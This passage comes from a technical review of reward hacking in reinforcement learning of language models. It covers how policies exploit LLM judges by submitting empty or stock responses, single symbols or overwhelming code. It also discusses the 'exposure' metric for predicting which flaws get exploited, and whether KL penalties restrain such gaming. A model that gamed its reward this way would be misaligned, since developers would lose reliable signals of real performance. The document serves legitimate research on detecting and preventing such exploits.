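Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular ones on math problems from four widely used training sets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after confirming that these agreed closely with human verdicts. When a checker accepted an answer from a strong reasoning model, the answer was correct at least 99% of the time. But the simplest checker rejected 14% of the correct answers, and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. One rejected response gave an angle as 45° when the known answer was π/4, which is the same angle. On questions from physics, finance and other subjects, the three checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of the correct answers.

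If the rule wrongly rejects a correct response but accepts another in the same group, the rejected response gets a negative advantage, and the update makes it less likely.

Huang and colleagues therefore combined a rule with a judge that reviewed only the answers the rule had rejected. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy using GRPO with no KL penalty. Its best average score on six math benchmarks was 57.3 with the combination and 55.0 with the rule alone, but training with the combination took about 26% longer. On the broader question set, a combination with a different judge gained 3.6 points on a graduate-level science benchmark. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise reports that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are harder to verify.

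However, the combination accepts an answer if either the rule or the judge does. An empty response always fails the rule and goes to the judge, so the rule gives no protection if the judge accepts it.

### What judges accept

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges accept responses without any content. They submitted ten such responses, consisting of blanks, punctuation or stock phrases that might introduce a solution, as answers to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks. Every acceptance was an error, so the share that a judge accepted is its false-positive rate. The table lists these rates alongside the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of answer checking.

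| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | False-positive rate, average | False-positive rate, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty text more than four times as often. A test of ordinary attempts contains few empty answers, so errors on them barely change the score. Similarly, for the judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b, agreement with it on ordinary responses poorly predicted how they would behave in training.

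Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined low false-positive rates with good accuracy, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the known answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Some evidence supports this. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

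Asking for reasoning before the verdict didn't help consistently either. Combined with a majority vote over five attempts, it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%.

The prompt probably also explains why two teams got very different results for the same judge. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B with 13 kinds of fake answer, and it accepted only 1.2% of the answers. Their usual prompt for general-purpose judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a developer has to measure it with the prompt that the training run will use.

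Across the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey in *Checking the Checkers*, answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while LLM judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. In one comparison they cite on a math benchmark, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Exceptions include a reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

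### From a flaw to a collapsed run

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. By the end, 94% of its outputs consisted of a single stock phrase, and the judge accepted about 90% of all outputs.

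Huang and colleagues got a similar result after fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check answers. Among answers that the rule had rejected, the fine-tuned judge recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. But when they trained a policy with this judge, the reward jumped at around step 450 while accuracy as measured by GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit single symbols or long runs of random characters. In one recorded verdict, the judge interpreted a lone symbol as a set containing the correct number. In a run on the broader question set, the policy's best science score was 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

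Before fine-tuning, the judge was less accurate and accepted lone symbols 24% of the time, yet the policy didn't exploit it in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the flaw, but a policy trained from the same starting point found the fine-tuned judge's flaws.

Chance also affects whether a policy finds a judge's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy trained against one judge collapsed in five of ten repetitions, mostly into empty outputs. Exploits can also involve complex outputs. *Gaia2* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, reports that an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the LLM judge and led it to accept wrong results. The team stopped the exploit by adding a check on style.

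### Errors that a policy can and can't use

A high error rate alone doesn't make a judge dangerous to train against. Suppose a judge makes its errors at random, whatever the response looks like. Gupta and Joshi show that the expected reward for a correct answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - (\text{false-positive rate}) - (\text{false-negative rate})$$

In their math comparison, J is 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the judge. As long as J is positive, correct answers still earn more on average than incorrect ones, and learning mainly slows down. In one study they cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a policy's final accuracy on a math benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Some other policies and settings tolerated much less noise.

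The outcome changes when the errors depend on something the policy can control. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using an accurate checker modified to also accept any response containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was a polite opening word, the policy learned to begin with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving early. When the keyword was the name of a programming language, the policy learned to write code-like text and make up the result. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the language name, compared with 85.6% under the unmodified checker.

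The overall error rate didn't predict these results. The checker that caused the total collapse had a very low false-positive rate at the start, because the starting policy rarely used the keyword. Another checker, which accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but caused only a plateau. Egashira and colleagues attribute the keywords' different effects to how often the starting policy used each keyword and how much each raised the reward.

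### Exposure

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) turns this idea into a prediction for real judges. GRPO can reinforce a flawed pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The paper defines a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the starting policy produces it, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of rewarded flaws per step.

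For example, suppose a step has 256 responses, 2% of them show a certain pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about three rewarded flaws per step. If the judge accepts another pattern 95% of the time, but the policy produces it only once in 5,000 responses, the exposure is about 0.05, or one rewarded flaw every 20 steps. If we tested only the judge, the second pattern would look like the more serious problem.

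The team studied 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer, most of them from Huang and colleagues' tests. They measured each judge's false-positive rate for each pattern on 471 math problems, using the same prompt as in training. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely produced these patterns on its own (19 of 174,760 sampled responses), so the team planted them before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every share.

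They then did 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps against seven judges, with the judge as the only reward and no KL penalty. Four judges each had three runs on hard problems and three on easy ones. The other three, held back to test whether the results would transfer, each had three runs on hard problems. The last three runs were controls without planted patterns. A rule-based checker that did not affect the reward determined which answers were really correct. The team counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

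The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, and was the one the starting policy produced most often in only 2. In 5 runs, it was neither.

Exposure also separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones better than the false-positive rate did, but by a smaller margin. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the first four judges, the exploited pattern has the higher exposure 97% of the time and the higher false-positive rate 94% of the time. The false-positive rate is therefore a good guide to which patterns are harmless, but it is less useful for choosing among the dangerous ones.

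### Tests of the prediction

In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than would be expected in practice. Lyu and colleagues also ran a smaller test with only two patterns per run, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that predictions based on exposure favored one pattern, while those based on either the production rate or the false-positive rate favored the other. They recorded their predictions before training. All six runs matched the predictions based on exposure. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

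| Judge | Exploited first: produced, accepted, exposure | Other pattern: produced, accepted, exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.1%, 61%, 3.33 | 0.6%, 90%, 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5%, 69%, 4.33 | 0.7%, 86%, 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.4%, 90%, 3.23 | 1.9%, 30%, 1.43 |

The 86% in the second row is for a stock phrase that Zhao and colleagues had also tried on Qwen2.5-7B, with a different prompt. In their tests, the judge accepted the phrase 4% to 24% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

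Higher exposure also brought earlier exploitation. In the main runs, the first exploited patterns had collected several hundred rewarded responses by the time the policy exploited them, so the number of steps before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The team's fitted curve puts exploitation near step 90 for an exposure of 3 and near step 45 for an exposure of 6. For an exposure of 0.3, well outside the range of the data, it gives about step 970. If this estimate is roughly right, the policy would eventually exploit many low-exposure flaws, but a short training stage would end before they spread.

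Removing the most exposed flaw didn't protect the run for long. The team repeated the run four times, each time using a rule to reject one pattern. In the two runs that blocked the pattern originally exploited first, the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern stayed rare because the judge accepted it 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the policy's average response.

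Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't be used to predict what happens after the first exploit has spread. Suppose most answers in each group use a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time. The average reward is then about 0.61, and honest attempts at hard problems earn less than that on average. A pattern with a 90% acceptance rate still has an advantage, provided the policy continues to produce it. In three of the four small runs where the less exposed pattern had the higher acceptance rate, it later replaced the more exposed one.

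### The more accurate judge did worse

The study included both the judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned and the original model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary responses (97.9% versus 93.3%). But on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

Both judges trained the same starting policies, so the difference came from the judges' errors. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the most successful patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. Every pattern exploited in the main runs had an exposure of at least 1.92. Only one of the original judge's three hard-problem runs had a pattern above that level, and that was the run in which the policy exploited it.

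This may explain the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' results. Training can go well even when a test easily reveals a flaw in the judge, if the policy rarely produces the pattern that triggers it or the judge rarely accepts that pattern. This doesn't mean that accuracy makes a judge worse. The most accurate of the first four judges, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out reasoning. It accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues had also trained against a larger version of xVerify, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

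### Why hard problems make exploits pay

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, no pattern spread, even with an exposure as high as 9.4. Early in training, the judges were equally strict on both sets, accepting 14.7% of the flawed responses in each.

The difference comes from GRPO's comparison within each group. If a judge rewards a share q of eight responses, each rewarded response has an advantage of

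$$\hat A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

In a group of eight responses, one that earns the only reward gets an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge rewards six of the eight, each of the six gets about 0.5. The extreme case is a problem that the policy can't solve at all. If the judge rejects all eight responses, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. But if one response contains a flawed pattern that the judge accepts, it gets the largest advantage a rewarded response can have in a group of eight.

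In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted flawed response therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. Dividing by the standard deviation causes only part of this gap, since Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, would still give such a response an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones.

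How often the judge rejects a flawed pattern also matters, because GRPO compares the pattern's reward with the average. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time. On hard problems, where the average response earns about 0.21, the pattern earns much more. On easy problems, where the average is about 0.64, it earns slightly less than an honest attempt, so GRPO makes it less common. Lyu and colleagues built this comparison into a second score, which separated exploited from unexploited patterns 99% of the time.

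Reasoning recipes often favor hard problems because a policy learns little from those it already solves. If the judge is fallible, favoring hard problems also increases the reward for exploiting its errors. However, the hard and easy sets came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### The same text for every question

A judge may accept an empty response to every question, but a particular wrong number is plausible only for some. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show why this difference matters by training a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that always accepted one particular wrong answer to each problem. This kept the checker's error rate fixed while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

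Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded responses were wrong. When the judge accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share ended at 16.0% on average. The model uses the same weights for all problems, so rejecting an answer on one problem also makes it less likely on the others, and accepting it makes it more likely. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

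The increase to 16.0% is uncertain because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The contrast between widely and narrowly accepted answers was more stable and appeared at every learning rate where training converged.

This is a toy model, but it helps explain why policies trained against judges end up writing generic text instead of plausible wrong answers. It also suggests which errors to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two corrections to the checker that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models' accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.

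### How far the prediction carries

Lyu and colleagues tested exposure on one small policy, on math problems with whole-number answers, over 300 steps. They looked for 14 patterns described in earlier work. A larger policy may develop a pattern that nobody has listed, as the Llama policy did when it praised its own refusals. The 12 main runs with exploitation also started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent, though each of the six small runs had its own version. Relying on one model family is common in this field. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in their survey use a Qwen model.

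The main limitation is that the patterns were planted. Without them, the policy exploited nothing in any of the three control runs, and even a judge that accepted every flawed answer would have given the patterns a combined exposure below 0.03. The two collapsed runs with 7-billion-parameter policies show that policies can find such flaws on their own. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues, so a pattern that appears once in 9,000 responses would turn up in about 60% of steps. But each response counts for less in a larger batch, so the threshold of 1.92 probably doesn't apply to other setups. Nobody has yet measured exposure before an ordinary run and then checked whether the policy finds the predicted flaw.

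Neither the 36 runs nor the ten additional ones had a KL penalty. The planted patterns were already fairly common in the starting policy, so a KL penalty relative to that policy would have penalized their increased use only slightly. It would more heavily penalize a pattern that the starting policy almost never produces, but no runs in the study test either case.

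## Would keeping the KL penalty have prevented the exploitation?

Several of the failed runs described so far had a KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.01, Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed into a stock phrase, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw growing exploitation of a weak judge. But neither team repeated its runs without the penalty, so the penalty may still have delayed or reduced the damage. Only a few experiments have trained the same policy against the same learned reward with and without a penalty, and their results conflict.

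### Where the penalty helped

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In some runs, a rule checked the final answer. In others, a small judge model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored the whole response for correctness, given the problem and the known answer, and the team rescaled that score to between 0 and 2. In both kinds of run, a response could earn up to three more points for format. Every problem has a known answer, so the team could measure true accuracy in every run. The penalty coefficient β was 0.05.

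The team also trained policies on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, against a reward model. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and later compared the policies' answers with reference answers, so it served as the gold evaluator. The table gives accuracy for GSM8K and win rates for AlpacaFarm.

| Task and reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
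|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LLM judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K, LLM judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

In the second row, policies trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger one ended up solving almost nothing. The penalty prevented this collapse, but the larger policy still reached only 55.5%, 17 points below what it reached with the same penalty and the rule in place of the judge.

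However, the 1.5-billion-parameter results come from one run per setting, and chance affects whether a policy finds an exploit. In the experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten identical runs collapsed. If each run here also had an even chance of collapsing, with or without the penalty, only the unpenalized run would collapse one time in four. The 0.5-billion-parameter policies had three runs per setting, and the 3.5-point gap is within the spread of those runs.

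The reward-model results are more consistent, with gains of 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 points. The team tried five penalty coefficients for the two smaller policies and two for the largest, and reported the best result for each. This favors the penalty a little, because the unpenalized runs had no coefficient to tune. But the largest gain came from the largest policy, for which the team tried only two coefficients.

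*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that a KL penalty had a large effect in a similar design, where a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood for true quality. Over five runs per setting, the median true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with the best KL coefficient. Even with the penalty, then, the true reward rose by only 0.44. The team chose the best coefficient using the true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

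### Where it made no difference

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the KL penalty on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the policies that had exploited a non-reasoning judge. They trained it against their 14-billion-parameter judge with coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and report similar reward hacking at every value.

They write that policies reached high training rewards when the coefficient was larger than 0.01. This is confusing, because a stronger penalty should make high rewards harder to reach, so they may have meant "smaller". If the sentence is correct, even the strongest penalties didn't stop the policy from learning to get high scores from the judge. If it is a slip, the stronger penalties kept the reward lower but the policy still ended up reward hacking, which would be stronger evidence against the penalty.

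Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence from the initial policy, the penalized policies earned a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score, so the extra proxy reward was all error. Otherwise, the penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which the team compares to stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

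### Equal steps or equal divergence

In the invented example from earlier, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 106 with a gain of 3.1. Suppose a penalty makes the policy settle at a divergence of 25, where the gain is 2.6. The policy keeps that gain however long the run continues. An unpenalized run passes through the same point, reaches the peak and eventually loses its entire gain. The two runs have the same gold score at equal divergence, but the penalty seems to have prevented the loss if we compare them late in training, and to have lowered the score by half a point if we compare them at the unpenalized run's peak.

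This accounts for most of Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K results, which compare policies after training. A rule that checks answers leaves little to exploit, so a policy that has moved less has mostly learned less, and the smaller policy lost about eight points. With the judge, accuracy in the unpenalized runs peaked early and then fell, so a policy that had moved less was more accurate. Stopping the unpenalized run at its peak would have closed at least part of the 54-point gap.

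The AlpacaFarm results are harder to explain this way, because the team had already stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. If the penalty only imitated early stopping, it should have added nothing. But the two experiments also differed in how they limited changes to the policy. Gao and colleagues used PPO, whose clipping limits how far the policy moves from its recent versions. They noticed that this limit seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did, but couldn't explain why. Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch, so clipping never took effect and the KL penalty was the main restraint on the policy. A penalty may add little when clipping already limits changes to the policy, and much more when it doesn't.

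Instability would explain the smallest AlpacaFarm policy's results better than exploitation would. Without a penalty, its best checkpoint was no better than the starting model, whereas overoptimization usually begins with a period of real improvement. The learning rate may have been too high for this policy, because the team tuned it only on the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

The gold score can also depend on how training reaches a given divergence from the starting policy, not just on the size of that divergence. In a summarization experiment with a gold reward model, Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering β in stages gave better results than any constant value. Periodically replacing the reference model did better still, even though in theory both methods lead to the same optimal policy.

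### Why the same β can be strong or weak

None of this explains why Liu, Yu and colleagues saw reward hacking at KL coefficients up to 0.1, twice the value that worked on GSM8K. A weaker judge can't be the reason, since theirs was much larger and fine-tuned for the task.

Run length might contribute. Their runs lasted up to 1,200 steps with four updates each, or 4,800 updates, compared with 500 to 1,000 on AlpacaFarm. But the AlpacaFarm runs used three times the learning rate, so the gap in how far the policies could move is smaller than the gap in updates. A longer run also shouldn't matter much if the penalty is strong enough to make the policy settle.

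A more likely reason is that β had a different meaning in the two experiments. Liu, Yu and colleagues used standard GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation s but leaves the penalty alone. For one group, the policy therefore maximizes

$$\frac{R}{s} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;=\; \frac{1}{s}\,\big(R - \beta s\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)$$

The KL penalty weakens as the policy learns to score well with the judge, because its coefficient, measured in points of the judge's score, is βs. Early in training, when scores in a group might vary by a full point, β = 0.1 gives a coefficient of about 0.1. Late in training, most scores are close to the maximum of 9. If eight responses are spread evenly between 8.8 and 9.0, s is about 0.07 and the coefficient falls to 0.007. A lead of 0.1 points then outweighs a divergence of 14 nats, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million response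 routine.

Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so their coefficient kept its full strength throughout. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it. A simple test would be to repeat the sweep without that division.

### The penalty that GRPO applies

The formula for the KL penalty also hides a choice that changes how it works. A trainer can't compute the KL divergence exactly, because that would require summing over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy sampled. There are three common estimators:

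$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}},\qquad k_2=\frac{1}{2}\Big(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

k₁ and k₃ both equal the KL divergence when averaged over the policy's samples, and k₃ usually varies less from sample to sample. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of the KL divergence can have the wrong gradient.

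The gradient depends on whether the trainer subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, as PPO usually does, or adds it to the loss and differentiates it, as GRPO does. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate how strongly each version pushes down the probability of a sampled response, before multiplying by β. If the trainer makes one update per batch, subtracting k₁ from the reward and adding k₂ to the loss both give a push of log(π/π_ref), which yields the correct gradient. Adding k₃ to the loss, as in GRPO, gives a push of 1 − π_ref/π.

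| Probability under the policy, relative to the reference | Correct push | GRPO's push |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as high | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 900 times as high | 6.80 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 times as high | 11.5 | 1.00 |
| One hundredth as high | −4.61 | −99 |

GRPO's KL penalty pushes against a new habit with a weight of at most 1, however rare the habit was under the reference model, but the weight pulling the policy back toward behavior it has abandoned has no limit. Averaged over many samples, this is the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference to the policy, rather than from the policy to the reference. The penalty therefore mainly discourages the policy from losing the reference's behavior. It only weakly discourages behavior the reference never showed, which is usually what exploiting a judge involves.

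For example, suppose the reference policy produces a flawed response once in 100,000 tries, and that response scores one point higher than all others. If rewards are not divided by their standard deviation and the whole response is treated as a single choice, training would settle at the share of flawed responses where the reward's pressure to produce them equals the penalty's pressure against them.

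| β | Flawed responses, correct gradient | Flawed responses, GRPO's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.15% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.007% | 50% |

With the correct gradient for the KL penalty, a moderate coefficient β nearly eliminates the flaw because the reference model so rarely produced it. With GRPO's gradient, the share of responses with the flaw settles at about 1 − β, almost regardless of how rare the flaw was. The penalty is usually justified as protection against responses the reference model hardly ever produced, but that argument applies much less to GRPO's version.

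A finite run may never get that far. Ackermann and colleagues added their KL term to the loss and still saw a benefit. Liu, Yu and colleagues give a GRPO objective with the term in the same place, so placement probably doesn't explain why those two teams disagree. Gao and colleagues subtracted their KL term from the reward and found no benefit at equal divergence, so a better gradient may not be enough.

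Some versions of the KL penalty don't restrain the policy. If the trainer adds k₁ to the loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient, leaving only noise that averages to zero. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a small math model this way with β = 0.5, the run was almost indistinguishable from one with no penalty. The k₂ and k₃ losses both restrained the policy, but k₂ kept it closer to the reference model and gave steadier rewards than k₃.

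*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of the KL penalty on math problems, using 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Subtracting k₁ from the reward was stable and gave better results on math and on science questions outside the training domain. Adding k₁ to the loss made some runs unstable, including the Llama runs at three of the four coefficients. Subtracting k₃ from the reward led to collapse, while adding it to the loss was stable despite its biased gradient.

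A developer who finds the KL penalty useless or harmful may therefore have tested only one implementation of it. Both of these studies show that the estimator affects stability and accuracy, but they used rewards that a program could check, so they did not test whether a better estimator would reduce the exploitation of a learned reward.

### What the correct penalty still permits

Even with the correct gradient, the penalty doesn't distinguish good responses from exploits. The penalized optimum keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for equally rewarded responses. Li and colleagues apply this result to a judge that only accepts or rejects responses. If a tenth of the accepted responses to a problem were wrong before training, a tenth are still wrong at the optimum for any positive β.

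The coefficient only determines how often the judge accepts a response. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image models, gives the size of this effect. At the optimum, the penalty allows the odds of success to grow by a factor of

$$e^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.5 that factor is 7.4, at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at β = 0.05 it is about 485 million.

Suppose that on a hard problem the reference policy writes a correct answer once in 1,000 tries and an empty phrase once in 100, and the judge accepts both. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.05, nearly all responses at the optimum are accepted, but 91% are the empty phrase and only 9% are correct. At β = 0.5, the phrase drops to 6.9% of responses and correct answers drop to 0.7%. A stronger penalty reduces the exploit only by reducing correct answers in the same proportion.

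Real training departs from this optimum because the model uses the same weights for every problem. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, the final share of wrong answers depended on how widely the checker accepted the same wrong answer across problems. A KL penalty doesn't change what the checker accepts.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection. A KL penalty restricts the set of policies training can reach, but training still maximizes proxy reward within that set. The paper argues for correcting the reward first.

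### Rare errors of enormous size

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the KL penalty fails when the proxy reward equals true quality plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, and be no better than the reference.

For example, suppose the chance that the reference policy writes a response with an error above t points is 1/t². An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million responses. If the policy raises this rate to five in a thousand, its average reward rises by at least about five points, but its KL divergence is only about 0.04. If it instead produces errors above a million in five of every million responses, it gains the same five points at a divergence of about 0.00007. In both cases the policy answers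 almost every prompt as before, so quality hasn't improved. The penalty depends on how often the policy produces such responses and how rare they used to be, but the size of the error can grow much faster than the penalty.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, true quality at the penalized optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. So whether the penalty can work depends on the errors, and changing the coefficient doesn't remove that dependence.

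The paper tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chat responses were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random text were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found an input that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but a chat model would almost never write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points.

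Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the failed runs. Liu, Yu and colleagues' judge couldn't give more than 9 points, and a bounded reward rules out this kind of failure. GRPO also limits the effect of outliers, because dividing by the standard deviation caps the advantage of a single high score.

The positive result doesn't apply to real reward models either, because it assumes that errors are independent of quality. A reward model that overrates long or confident answers violates that assumption. The paper concludes that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

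### A penalty that grows faster

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)} - 1\right]$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. A response that becomes a million times as likely enters the KL average as about 14 and the chi-squared average as a million. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as the policy targets larger errors, but the chi-squared divergence stays at about 25.

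This gives a guarantee that KL doesn't. Let r be the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over the reference policy's responses. If we measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

As long as the right-hand side is positive, the policy is better than the one it started from. A better proxy lets the policy move further before this guarantee no longer holds.

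The earlier example with three kinds of response shows how quickly that can happen. Proxy and true quality have a correlation of 0.996 in that example because the flawed response is too rare to affect the figure much.

| β in the KL penalty | Flawed response | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.62 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
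| 0.1 | 97.8% | 6.66 | 955 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

As the policy exploits the flaw more, the KL divergence grows about elevenfold and the chi-squared divergence grows nearly 900-fold. A developer who tracked the chi-squared divergence would therefore get a much stronger warning.

In practice, the chi-squared penalty improved only modestly on the KL penalty. In the chat experiment, the best chi-squared penalty reached a median true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty. That difference is about half the standard deviation across the KL runs. Results with the chi-squared penalty also varied less from run to run, and it worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters more to a developer who can't measure true reward.

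The team also found that small changes in each action can add up to a very different situation over many steps, which could be a problem for agents. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a KL penalty on individual actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the starting policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on the states and actions the policy reached gave −47,600. For single responses to a prompt, measuring divergence over individual actions is equivalent to measuring it over the states and actions reached.

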